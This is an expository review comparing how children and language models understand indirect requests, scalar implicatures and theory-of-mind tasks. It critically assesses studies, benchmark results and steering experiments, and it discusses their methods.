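Children of the same age differ in how well they understand requests, so psychologists look for other abilities that vary with this one. Smyth (2009), in *Children's understanding of relevancy violations and theory of mind acquisition*, asked children between 18 months and four years old for toys, saying either "Give me the…" or "Have you got the…?" Some toys were in view. Others were behind the child, or the child had to identify them from an event shared with the experimenter or from a feeling or belief that wasn't obvious at the time.

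Children with better spoken language and working memory were better at understanding requests that depended on more than what was in front of them. In the two experiments involving feelings and beliefs, success was also related to performance on a false-belief test. Age made a further difference that none of these measures explained. The link with memory makes sense because a child has to remember a shared event to know which toy an adult means. Requests that referred to past events were also the hardest, and the younger children did no better than chance on them. The correlation may therefore reflect the demands of these particular requests more than what children need to understand requests in general.

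Other evidence about executive function, the abilities people use to control attention and resist impulses, is also modest, like the borderline link between self-control and understanding "some" among the children in Texas and Florida.

Marocchini and colleagues tested language and theory of mind in 61 Italian children. An experimenter had to copy a drawing of a farm without looking at it, and the child had to help. She asked for colours directly ("What color is the grass?"), indirectly ("I don't remember the color of the grass") or with a hint ("The color of the grass is hard to remember"). The children replied in words, so they couldn't give the right answer just by following an urge to do something with the toys or pencils. They also heard two false-belief stories. In the harder one, a boy secretly discovers his birthday present, and the children had to say what his mother believes he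 is expecting.

| Average score | Typically developing, 5–6 | Typically developing, 9–12 | Autistic, 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions (out of 4) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Indirect requests (out of 4) | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Hints (out of 4) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| False-belief stories (out of 2) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Grammar test scores did not predict success with any kind of request. Theory of mind predicted success only with hints, and only among the older typically developing children. In the statistical model, each additional false-belief story a child in this group passed was associated with a score on hints about half a point higher, out of four. This is a fair-sized effect, but it is one result among many comparisons and comes from 28 children.

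It is also odd that these children did no better with hints than five-year-olds, who had much more trouble with the stories. The older children's scores vary so widely that most of the children must have answered nearly all the hints or hardly any. The experimenter also made remarks that needed no reply, such as "I will let you look at it when it's done." A ten-year-old could reasonably have thought that a comment about the grass needed no reply either. Marocchini and colleagues suggest that the younger children didn't distinguish between the three forms. They knew the game was about helping with the drawing, and they could tell from the word "color" what to help with.

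### Autistic children and indirect requests

If children needed theory of mind to understand indirect requests, children who struggle with false-belief tests should also struggle with such requests. Many autistic children find these tests difficult, so psychologists have often expected them to take indirect requests literally.

Kissine and colleagues gave the Mr Potato Head game to 15 autistic children aged 7 to 12, as well as to the three-year-olds. All 15 took "He has no hat on!" as a request, and they generally ignored the same words when they were a comment on a magazine. But the experiment did not test the children's theory of mind, and the autistic children were several years older than the comparison group.

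In the Italian experiment, half of the 14 autistic children failed the easier false-belief story, yet all 14 answered every "I don't remember" request correctly. A child therefore doesn't have to pass such a test to understand this kind of request. Theory of mind may still matter, because the term also covers recognising what people want. A child could understand that the experimenter wanted to know a colour without following what a mother falsely believes about her son.

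Some autistic children may have responded only to the word "color". That could help explain why they did better with "I don't remember the color" than with the hint, but not why they did better with it than with a direct question. Marocchini and colleagues suggest lapses of attention or the position of "color" in the sentence as explanations. With so few children, chance may also have played a part.

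Older studies of autistic adults, which Marocchini and colleagues review, suggest that relying on key words can cause mistakes. When Rhea Paul and Donald Cohen told participants "You shouldn't color the house blue", they tended to colour it blue. In Sally Ozonoff and Judith Miller's experiment, participants sometimes took "Can you water the lawn?" as a request even in a story about a town short of water. They recognised the familiar form of a request when the speaker was only asking a question, which is the opposite of taking requests too literally.

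Understanding a request and explaining it are separate skills for autistic children too. Gilbert MacKay and Adrienne Shaw found that autistic children aged 8 to 11 understood hints such as "That cake looks delicious", but had more trouble than other children explaining why the speaker hadn't asked directly.

Results for other inferences are mixed. Several studies found that autistic people can infer "not all" from "some", although at least one later study found otherwise. Autistic people have had more difficulty with irony and with noticing when someone breaks a conversational rule. In both autistic and other children, vocabulary predicts understanding of metaphors better than theory of mind does. These differences are hard to explain if every inference about a speaker depends on one general ability to read minds.

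### Changing what children experience

So far, the evidence about learning comes from watching families and comparing children who already differ. A talkative child gets more responses, and those responses may make the child more talkative. Parents and children share genes as well as conversations. Researchers can't raise a child without interaction to see what the child would fail to learn, so they have tried adding to the interaction children already get.

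The largest attempt is a randomised trial with babies, reported by Salter, Bannard and colleagues (2025) in *Learning mechanisms influencing infants' early socio-pragmatic abilities*. Starting when their baby was around six months old, families received links to short videos about three times a month. They were randomly assigned to videos about either communicating with babies or physical health. When the babies were 12 months old, the researchers analysed home videos from 125 families. Parents who had received the communication videos responded more often in ways relevant to what their baby was trying to communicate. Their babies also more often pointed, showed or gave things, or looked at the parent while making a sound.

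Because families were randomly assigned their videos, this is much better evidence of cause than a correlation. However, only about a third of the families in the trial sent in a home video, and those families may have been unusually keen. A responsive parent could also draw more gestures from a baby during the recording without the baby having learned to communicate more in general. Salter and colleagues measured babies' attempts to communicate, not how well they understood other people.

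Experiments with older children give more specific evidence. *Why Is Theory of Mind Important for Referential Communication?* reviews evidence that two-year-olds can give suitable information when asked to clarify an ambiguous message, and that children may learn from such requests. They seem to learn more when the listener explains what caused the misunderstanding or asks a specific question. Unlike "What?", a question such as "Do you mean the big dog or the small one?" shows a child what was missing. These studies also concern how children learn to make themselves clear, rather than how they learn to understand others. The brief training that helped Greek five-year-olds reject "some" did address understanding, but it was combined with new stories, so its separate effect is unknown.

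Fourtassi points out that researchers can't control a child's surroundings for the years that language takes to develop, and can't study the process in animals. Fourtassi's group uses language models as substitute learners because researchers can choose everything a model reads and can reward it for sentences that a parent would be unlikely to question.

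## Tests of implied meaning in language models

A language model can't look or point, so researchers test it with text. This lets them give it thousands of items and often read off the exact probability it assigns to anything that might come next.

### One sentence, three tests

A listener who hears "The movie is good" may infer that it isn't excellent, because the speaker could have said "excellent" instead. This is a scalar implicature, like inferring "not all" from "some". *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) used such sentences to compare two ways of testing models.

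The more direct method is to compare probabilities. The researcher gives the model "The movie is good" and calculates how likely it is to continue with "The movie is not excellent" and with "The movie is excellent". The model passes if the sentence with "not" is more probable. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. This method doesn't involve asking the model a question, so it also suits base models, which may not answer questions at all.

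The researcher can also have the model choose an answer. One of Cho's prompts lists the two sentences as options 1 and 2, and the model picks the one that follows from "The movie is good". Another prompt gives only one of the sentences, and the model answers yes or no to whether it follows.

A third way is to ask the model what the speaker thought of the movie and have it explain its answer. A good explanation would mention that someone who thought the movie was excellent would probably have said so. But somebody has to grade the explanation, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) cites evidence that models' explanations can systematically misrepresent the reasons for their answers.

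Some researchers ask models for an explanation only as a step towards choosing an answer. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) had 12 models give a justification before answering each multiple-choice question. Justifying first changed accuracy by three percentage points or less for 11 of the models.

### How well models do

In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) gave seven models nearly the same multiple-choice test that 374 adults had taken. It covered seven phenomena, including irony, metaphor, jokes, broken maxims of conversation and indirect requests. In one item, Nate is leaving home when his wife points to a full garbage bag and asks, "Are you going out?" One answer is that she wants him to take the garbage out, and another is the literal reading, that she wants to know his plans. The other two are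 distractors, such as that she wants him to bring his friends over.

The smallest models did no better than chance. The best, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, came close to the adults on some tasks but chose the right punchline for a joke only 55% of the time. When the stronger models and the adults made mistakes, both tended to choose the literal answer.

Models have since improved greatly on these questions. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight models on items from the same collection in *PILAPS*. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 97% in English, with its built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, and got every joke item right.

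Cao and colleagues also wrote 60 harder questions in each language about scenes from an American and a Chinese sitcom. Ten native speakers of each language answered them too.

| Type of question | Gemini, English | Native speakers, English | Gemini, Chinese | Native speakers, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 78% | 66% | 85% | 66.5% |
| Irony | 95% | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Broken maxims | 87% | 79% | 90% | 91% |

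Cao and colleagues emphasise that most of the models did worse than the native speakers. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, got only 27% of the English jokes right. But Gemini beat the native speakers in five of the six comparisons and nearly tied in the other. Ten people per language is a small sample, but these results seem to offer little evidence that the best models lag behind people.

When models fail, they often take the speaker literally. Across all eight models, literal readings made up 79% of the errors on the older English items. *VakyArth* (2026) reports a similar tendency among five models in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

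Arai and Ren found that models can also read too much into a remark. They kept a question the same and varied the situation, so that each wrong answer would be right in another situation. In one item, a timid guest asks a host sitting by a draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" to get the window closed. In another, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

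On the 400 hardest items, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%, while people averaged 88%. The way Arai and Ren selected the items probably exaggerates this gap. They kept an item only if at least four of five people agreed on the answer, and chose many of the hard items because models had disagreed with people. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

As of late 2026, the strongest models answer nearly all standard questions about implied meaning correctly, and they can match or beat people on short scenes from sitcoms. Small models still do much worse.

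### Some words imply more than others

Adults draw some scalar implicatures more often than others. They usually take "some" to mean "not all", but they are much less likely to conclude from "The coffee is warm" that it isn't hot. Linguists call this variation scalar diversity, and it can be used to check whether a model has learned more than a general rule that using a weaker word implies the stronger one doesn't apply. A model with only that rule would treat every pair of words the same way, and could outscore adults on a test that counts the inference as correct every time.

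Cho took 60 pairs of words from earlier research with people and had GPT-4o write 100 sentences for each pair. Cho then tested three sizes each of Flan-T5 and Qwen2, all small by current standards. The largest had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Cho gave each model the probability comparison and three wordings of the question, both in the yes-or-no form and as a choice between two sentences.

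The models nearly always drew fewer inferences in the probability comparison than when Cho asked them a question. The two kinds of score were only weakly related. Most correlations were between about 0.10 and 0.25, and some were negative.

To look for scalar diversity, Cho ranked the pairs by how strongly they tend to trigger the inference and measured how steeply each model's score fell along that ranking. A slope of zero means the model treated all the pairs alike.

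| Test | Slopes for Flan-T5 | Slopes for Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability comparison | −1.2 to −1.9 | About −0.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions | −0.2 to −2.4 | −0.5 to −2.3 |
| Choice between two sentences | −1.2 to −2.3 | Zero or almost zero in eight of nine cases |

In the choice test, Qwen2 often scored near 100% while showing no scalar diversity. It may have been applying the general rule, or it may simply have favoured the answer "1". In the prompts that Cho gives as examples, the sentence with "not" is always option 1, so a model that always chose "1" would get a perfect score and a slope of zero, whatever the sentences meant. Hu and Levy avoided this problem in their tests by presenting the options in both orders.

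The yes-or-no results are better evidence of scalar diversity, but a model could pass without accepting the inference. It passed if it gave "yes" a higher probability for "The movie is not excellent" than for "The movie is excellent", even if "no" was more likely both times. Cho also doesn't report how closely each model's scores for the 60 pairs correlate with adults' judgements. The study shows that some small models distinguish between pairs when asked in some ways, but it doesn't show whether they do so as adults do, and it included none of the strongest models.

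### Why the method matters

Hu and Levy had found nearly the opposite in tests of more basic knowledge about language. They tested six models on predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between continuations such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and recognising grammatical sentences. Comparing the probabilities a model assigned generally worked as well as or better than asking it a question such as "What word is most likely to come next?" The less a question resembled ordinary text prediction, the less the model's answers agreed with its own probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about language doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge being tested.

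The difference probably arises because people follow grammar when they write but leave implicatures unstated. They write "Every child has studied" far more often than "Every child have studied", so a model trained to predict text learns to give the first a higher probability. But someone who calls a movie good seldom adds that it isn't excellent, and may well go on to praise it more. "The movie is not excellent" is also one word longer than "The movie is excellent", which tends to lower its probability. A model may therefore rate the negated sentence as improbable even if it could draw the inference when asked.

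Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether difficult test formats hurt weaker models' performance more than stronger models'. They borrowed the idea of task demands from developmental psychology, where it means difficulties in a test that are separate from the ability being measured, such as having to understand a complicated question. They gave 13 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, easier and harder versions of the same tests. For example, the harder version of one test required a model to write the missing numbers in a pattern, while the easier version only required it to give the right numbers a higher probability than the wrong ones.

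The harder format generally lowered scores, and it affected small models more than large ones in the tests of number patterns, word prediction and grammar. In a fourth test, which used trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, the difference between small and large models wasn't statistically significant. An easier format could also reveal an ability earlier in a model's training. None of these tests involved implicatures, but the results suggest that a small model that fails one kind of question may still be able to draw the inference.

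Psychologists face the same problem with children, as Hu and Frank point out. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects that someone names, long before they can say the names. Similarly, the five-year-olds who accepted "some" for "all" could nearly always pick "all" when they heard both descriptions. Offering a model two sentences may also help it, by supplying the alternative it would otherwise have to generate. But a model, like a child, can compare two descriptions without inferring anything from either.

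A child or a model may also misunderstand what the question is about. Cho asks whether one "can conclude" that a movie isn't excellent from the statement that it is good. In strict logic one can't, so a model that answers no may have treated the question as a logic problem, just as children may have misunderstood Piaget's questions.

The comparison has limits. Psychologists can name some of what makes a task hard for a child, such as remembering several facts or holding back a response. Hu and Frank acknowledge that nobody knows how such difficulties correspond to what happens inside a model. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the comparison altogether, arguing that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, since extra time wouldn't help it as it helps a person who has misread a sentence. Hu and Levy reply that a model's probabilities can contain information that it fails to use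 when it answers a question.

### Taking an implicature back

Speakers can cancel an implicature, so researchers can test whether a model changes its interpretation when a speaker does this. Suppose Bo offers to help, and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Bo can infer that Cai still needs someone to do it. If Aya adds that Cai must have found someone by now, Bo should reconsider that inference.

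Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested this with 271 items. Some were invented dialogues, while others came from newspaper articles and recorded telephone conversations. In one recording, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course", implying that the family plays golf there, but later cancels that implication by saying that the house is taking up their time. Linguists checked the items, and 90 people rated the likelihood of each interpretation on a seven-point scale. No one saw the same item both with and without the cancelling remark.

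The researchers tested 28 model versions from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT families, including some with reasoning switched on. The models had to say whether each interpretation was true or false. A model counted as recognising an implicature if it gave "true" a higher probability than "false", and as recognising the cancellation if the probability of "true" fell after the cancelling remark. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of implicatures recognised, cancellations recognised, and items where both happened.

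| Items | People | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Qwen 3 32B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 uses of "some" | 100 / 100 / 100 | 83 / 93 / 80 | 93 / 98 / 91 |
| 31 newspaper passages | 90 / 90 / 90 | 84 / 87 / 81 | 90 / 90 / 84 |
| 144 invented dialogues | 91 / 97 / 90 | 81 / 82 / 76 | 77 / 95 / 76 |
| 50 telephone exchanges | 78 / 92 / 72 | 44 / 36 / 34 | 42 / 84 / 40 |

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models don't yet understand unspoken beliefs as well as people do, especially in natural conversation. GPT-5.4's telephone results look particularly bad, but the scoring probably makes the model look worse than it is.

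For the open models, the researchers could read the exact probability of "true", so even a tiny drop counted as recognising a cancellation. They couldn't do this for the GPT models, so they collected ten answers to each question and counted the "true" answers. If all ten were already "false" before the cancelling remark, the count couldn't fall, and the model failed the item. GPT-5.4 often rejected the interpretations of the telephone exchanges before the remark, so its count had little room to fall.

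Another result supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced the cancelling remark with an outright denial of the implicature, GPT-5.4 Thinking still passed only 50% of the telephone items. It seems much more likely that the model had never accepted many of the implicatures than that a model this strong can't understand an outright denial.

A similar problem affects the conclusion that models are better at keeping beliefs than changing them. After an irrelevant remark, GPT-5.4 Thinking stayed on the same side of true or false for 96% of the telephone items. After a remark that supported the implicature, it answered "true" more often for only 32%, but it could not do so for any item where all ten of its answers were already "true".

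The standard for recognising an implicature was also easier for people than for models. People passed an item if their average rating was above their usual level, and half the items used to set that level contained a cancelling remark. A person could pass by rating an interpretation as fairly likely, whereas a model had to be more likely to answer "true" than "false". For example, living near a golf course suggests that someone plays golf there, but a careful reader might still hesitate to call that interpretation true.

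These problems don't fully explain the results. Qwen 3 32B Thinking recognised 84% of the cancellations in the telephone exchanges, but it had accepted fewer than half of the original implicatures. The size of the gap between people and models is uncertain, and it may depend as much on how readily each commits to a guess as on what each can infer.

### Training data and surface cues

Models may have seen the test questions in training. This is a serious concern for jokes from sitcoms, because the right answer is the original punchline and scripts are available online. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and shortened the scenes, but a model could still remember the punchline. Memory is a less convincing explanation for Gemini's success with irony and broken maxims, because Cao and colleagues wrote those answers themselves.

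A model can also benefit from practice on similar questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task", as distinct from leaking the test itself, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They show that it distorts comparisons between models, though they don't consider it malpractice. If a newer model has had more practice with multiple-choice questions about hidden meanings, its higher score may partly reflect familiarity with the format. This makes it harder to say why models have improved, although a model that has learned from practice may still be able to do the task.

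Another objection is that models may rely on surface cues, such as particular words, without working out what the speaker means. When Hu and colleagues scrambled the words of the stories, the best models still did reasonably well on most tasks other than metaphor, so they must have been getting much of their information from the words alone. The researchers didn't test people on the scrambled stories, and people might do better on them than one would expect.

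Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the conversation and asked models whether each interpretation was true. Llama 3.3 70B still accepted every interpretation of "some". But it is sensible to believe, even without the conversation, that some, but not all, places charge a certain tax, and a good listener uses such background knowledge. A high score without the conversation therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores the conversation when it has one.

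A model's score is more informative when compared with its score without the conversation. Gemma 3 4B accepted 70% of the interpretations of telephone exchanges, far more than GPT-5.4 Thinking. But Gemma accepted 92% without the conversation, so its apparent success probably came from a tendency to answer "true". GPT-5.4 Thinking accepted 81% of the interpretations of invented dialogues with the conversation and only 44% without it, so it was clearly using what the speakers said.

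Rathkopf and Millière, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), warn against two ways of underestimating models. One is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of ability, which they compare to judging what a very nervous student knows from a bad exam result. The other is to dismiss a strategy just because people don't use it. The second warning is a good reply to the claim that using word patterns can never count as understanding. But a strategy that gives the same answer after the speaker's meaning has changed is a poor one for people and models alike. Cancelled implicatures, and Arai and Ren's repeated questions in new situations, are therefore better tests than isolated examples.

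### Looking inside a model

Hu and colleagues describe two possible explanations for models' correct answers. The models may rely on patterns of words, or they may have formed rough representations of people's beliefs and wishes by learning to predict text, since so much writing describes these. The results are consistent with both explanations.

Researchers can look for such representations in a model's internal activity. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers turns the text into lists of numbers. In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, Cho (2026) extracted these numbers from four open models: Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and OLMo. The sentences came in sets of three, such as "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and versions that began with "All pets" and "Not all pets". Cho used 121 pairs of words, with 100 sets of sentences for each pair.

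Cho subtracted the numbers for the "all" sentence from those for the "not all" sentence to find a direction, *v*, that leads from one meaning to the other. Cho then moved the representation of the "some" sentence, *h*, in this direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The value of α sets how far steering moves the representation. Cho counted the result as a pragmatic reading if it was more similar to "not all" than to "all". This was rare before steering, perhaps because "some pets" and "all pets" differ by one word, while "not all pets" adds a negation.

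Steering every sentence by the same amount greatly increased the number of pragmatic readings, but it removed the differences between pairs of words, and the correlation with the models' original preferences was close to zero. Cho then sorted the pairs into five grades by how strongly the weaker word implies that the stronger one doesn't apply, and steered the top grade most. "Some" and "all" were in the top grade, and "pretty" and "beautiful" were in the bottom one. This also produced more pragmatic readings, and the correlation with the original preferences rose to between 0.27 and 0.39.

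The experiment doesn't establish Cho's conclusion that the models encode the differences between scalar words and that steering can recover them. Moving a representation from "all" towards "not all" should make it more similar to "not all" even if the model never draws the inference. The stronger effect on the top grades is also unsurprising, because Cho steered those pairs more strongly. The correlations might mean that the models' original preferences already matched people's to some extent, or only that weaker steering left more of those preferences intact.

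Cho altered the numbers after extracting them and didn't feed them back into the models, so the experiment can't show whether steering changes a model's answers. A stronger test would steer the model while it answers, move every pair by the same amount, and check whether its answers change more for "some" than for "pretty".

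## Studies that give children and language models the same tests

In the Conversational Violations Test, children hear two answers to a question and point to the silly or rude one. Askari and colleagues adapted it for BabyLMs, small models trained on about as many words as a child hears, and compared the models' scores with those of the children who took the original test in 1996.

### Grice's maxims for small models

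Askari and colleagues had GPT-4 write four new exchanges modelled on each of the original 25, and then reword every question twice. In one exchange, the question "What did you see at the zoo?" has the answers "The lions" and "Some animals", and the second gives too little information. Two of the researchers checked every exchange for problems such as words a child wouldn't know. This produced 375 exchanges, and changing the speakers' names raised the total to 2,250. The rewordings and new names leave the answers unchanged, so there are only 125 different pairs of answers, or 25 for each of the test's five rules.

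The researchers calculated the probability that each model assigned to each of the two answers after the question, adjusted for length. A model passed if it assigned the better answer the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5. They tested four kinds of BabyLM, each in two versions, one trained on up to 10 million words and the other on up to 100 million. They also tested OLMo-1B, a base model trained on 3 trillion tokens. The BabyLM columns below show the average of four models, with the range of their overall scores in brackets.

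| Rule | BabyLMs, up to 10 million words | BabyLMs, up to 100 million words | OLMo-1B | Children aged about 6 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give enough information | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Leave out what is redundant | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Be truthful | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Be relevant | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Be polite | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Overall | 0.58 (0.50–0.65) | 0.65 (0.58–0.70) | 0.79 | 0.86 |

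Like the children, the BabyLMs had the most trouble with the amount of information and did best on truthfulness. Training on more words helped most with the amount of information and hardly at all with politeness. OLMo-1B beat the children on both rules about information. Its worst score was for politeness, and four of the eight BabyLMs did better on it.

### How much the comparison shows

The figures for children come from only eight participants, who gave 40 answers in total for each rule. A score of 0.58 means they got about 23 right. Even if the answers were independent, the children's true success rate could be from about 0.42 to 0.71, so they may have been guessing.

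OLMo-1B's lead over children is doubtful. It averaged about 0.80 on the two rules about information, compared with 0.68 for the eight children. But the 24 Italian five-year-olds who later took a version of the test averaged 22 out of 25 overall. Even if all their mistakes were in the ten exchanges about information, they would have averaged 0.70 on those, and their actual average was probably higher.

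Accounts of the 1996 results also disagree. One gives the children an overall score of 0.86, which is between 21 and 22 out of 25, but another gives their average as 17. The two figures would be consistent if the lower one left out politeness, because the children's scores on the other 20 exchanges add up to 16.8.

A bigger problem is that the children looked for the silly answer, while the models were scored on which answer they gave the higher probability. "Some animals" consists of common words, so a model may give it a high probability even if it could recognise that the answer is unhelpful. One of the BabyLMs trained on 10 million words favoured the more informative answer only 33% of the time. That is well below chance, so something biased it towards the vague answers, most likely word frequency. Word frequency would instead help the model on truthfulness, because people seldom write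 that it is raining popcorn.

Children and the models may therefore have difficulty with information for different reasons. Children may struggle to work out what the questioner wants to know, while the models may just favour common words. Researchers could check this by comparing each answer's probability after the question with its probability without it. Askari and colleagues adjusted only for length and acknowledge that word frequency may have biased the scores.

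OLMo-1B's low score on politeness may similarly reflect how people write more than any inability to recognise rudeness. When someone asks "Do you like my new haircut?", the rude answer is "It looks awful." People write such things online, and OLMo-1B learned from a lot of web text.

Some of the "violations" would also be fine in the right setting. "He wears clothes" is pointless to say about a friend, but Askari and colleagues note that it would be informative if everyone else were naked. This probably matters less than the difference in method. In a Japanese version of the test, adults could identify the poor answers without further context and explain what was wrong with them.

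In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) examined whether models that judge answers well also produce good ones. One of their tasks used questions that assume something false, such as "How old is the current king of France?" Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, rarely challenged the assumption in their own replies but were moderately good at judging whether a reply had challenged it. The judging task was easier in one respect, because its prompt stated the false assumption. Across the study's three tasks, judging an item correctly didn't reliably predict answering it well.

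The BabyLM test falls between judging answers and producing them, since a model doesn't write an answer but its score depends on what it would be likely to write. Asking the models to name the silly answer would match the children's task better, but BabyLMs might then fail simply because they didn't understand the question.

The difference in relevance is harder to dismiss. The children got all 40 of these exchanges right, while BabyLMs trained on up to 100 million words averaged 0.70. People mostly answer the question they are asked, so text prediction should teach a model that "My socks are green" is an unlikely reply to a question about the weekend, but these models had apparently learned this only partly.

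These models also had more exposure to language than the word counts suggest. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, point out that most BabyLMs go through their training text several times. Ten passes through 100 million words make a billion, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Researchers also disagree about what mix of language would be realistic for a child. Only 58% of one standard BabyLM collection is transcribed speech. Bazin and colleagues found that training on speech to children instead of Wikipedia made no consistent difference to how well models learned grammar, which suggests that children and models learn differently.

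### Theory-of-mind tests for schoolchildren

An earlier study, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023), compared larger models with older children. It tested 11 models current in spring 2023, including four base models and seven with some form of instruction tuning, and 73 children at two schools in the Netherlands. The researchers also gave the models rewritten versions of the first two tests below to make it harder for them to rely on memory.

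| Test | Example | Children | How the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne | Where will Sally look for a ball that Anne moved while she was away? A harder story asks what one character thinks another believes. | 37, aged 7 to 8 | Most beat the children on the easier story. On the harder one, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly did. |
| Strange Stories | A girl who wanted a rabbit gets a pile of books and says she is happy. Is that true, and why does she say it? | The same 37 | GPT-4 was nearly perfect, and several other tuned models matched or beat the children. Base models did worse than children on most stories. |
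| Imposing Memory | Did Helen think Sam did not believe that she knew where the shop was? | 36, aged 9 to 10 | Only GPT-4 did consistently well. |

Strange Stories comes closest to testing pragmatics, because a character's words and intentions differ. The other two tests mainly concern beliefs. *At the heart of human communication* reports a moderate overall link between pragmatic ability and theory of mind across seven clinical groups. The link was strong in some groups and negligible in others, so a model's score on Sally-Anne is weak evidence of whether it can understand a hint.

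The children averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on the easier Sally-Anne story, although by the age of four or five most children can say where Sally will look. These children had to read the story on a screen and type their answers, and their explanations counted for two of the three points. A model that outscores them may just be better at reading and writing.

### Is instruction tuning like an upbringing?

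Averaged over the three tests, none of the base models reached the children's level, but some of the large tuned models exceeded it. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that this is because tuning rewards replies that take the other person into account, much as people reward children for cooperating in conversation and may shut them out if they don't. On this proposal, a base model may already have most of the knowledge it needs, and tuning teaches it to use that knowledge appropriately.

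The experiment can't really test this, partly because base models took a different version of the tests. The researchers had these models complete sentences such as "Sally will look for the ball in the". They gave base models the correct answer before asking why Sally would look there, while tuned models had to explain their own answers, even wrong ones. On the Imposing Memory test, the base models also saw two examples of how to answer.

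This extra help should have raised the base models' scores, so it doesn't explain why they did worse. But the form of the questions may also have affected the scores. The tuned version of GPT-3 did badly on Sally-Anne in this study, although it had done much better when Michal Kosinski tested it with sentences to complete. Van Duijn's group thinks the form of the question probably caused the difference.

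Comparing the same model before and after tuning would give the clearest evidence. The study includes one such pair, two versions of the small model Falcon, and its results don't support the proposal. The tuned version failed every question about the harder Sally-Anne story, while the base version apparently kept up with the children even when the story was completely new. One small model doesn't refute the proposal, but most of the other models also differ in size and training data, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of tuning.

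The tuned models also differ in how they learned. Flan-T5 learned from examples of tasks with correct answers, without being rewarded for cooperating, yet it still beat the children on the harder Strange Stories. Practice at answering questions may therefore explain much of what van Duijn and colleagues attribute to learning to cooperate.

Later studies compared models with adults. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) used new questions about nested beliefs, similar to those in Imposing Memory. GPT-4 did about as well as adults overall and better on the most deeply nested beliefs, which had six levels.

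*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports tests of 1,907 people and two families of models. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising indirect requests and false beliefs, but did badly at recognising when someone had been tactless by accident. Follow-up tests suggested that it could infer what the speaker didn't know but tended not to commit to that conclusion. Llama 2 did better than people on the same stories, apparently because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whether or not that was right. The models tested are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

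### Choosing "a" or "the"

Toddlers can't reliably answer questions, so Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, compared them with models using the children's choices between "a" and "the" in ordinary conversation. People generally say "the dog" when the listener can tell which dog they mean, and "a dog" when they are introducing one. Choosing the right word therefore requires some attention to what the conversation has already established.

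The researchers used recordings of 12 English-speaking children aged two to three talking with their mothers. Wherever a child had said "a" or "the" before a noun, the researchers gave 45 models, including many BabyLMs, the preceding conversation and measured how likely each model was to use each word. They focused on cases where the mother had just mentioned the same thing. In one exchange, a mother asked what happened in "the carwash" and the child said "Train's had a carwash." Children switched between "a" and "the" like this 23% of the time, about as often as adults talking to each other. Several models trained on about 10 million words would have switched 43% of the time.

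Those models had learned that most nouns can follow either word, but their choice between the two seems to have depended little on which one suited the conversation. Only two of the 45 models passed both tests, combining words freely and changing them at the right rate. One was trained on 100 million words and the other on 30 billion. The researchers estimate that the children had heard at most 10 to 20 million.

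The number of models that passed isn't very meaningful, because one model failed with a rate of 25% while another passed with 24%. A model could also change the word at the right rate but in the wrong places. The gap between 23% and 43% is much more convincing, though some models may have seen these recordings in training.

*BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) turned 19 tasks from child psychology into multiple-choice questions for two BabyLMs. One task resembles the "naughty teddy" version of Piaget's number task. The model trained on 10 million words got all 11 questions right, while the one trained on 100 million got six. This is weak evidence that more training text made the second model worse at understanding number, because with only 11 questions, a slight preference for the word "same" could have a large effect. Dhole tested no children, so the models' results can only be compared with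 the ages at which children passed the original tasks, which often used toys and spoken instructions.

### Why equal scores don't show equal development

The age group that GPT-4 appears to match depends on the test. *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* cites research in which it performs like a six-year-old on false-belief tasks. It beat children aged 7 to 10 in the Dutch study and matched adults on nested beliefs. In children, many abilities usually develop at around the same time, so one short test can reveal something about the rest, but nobody has shown that a model's abilities are linked in this way.

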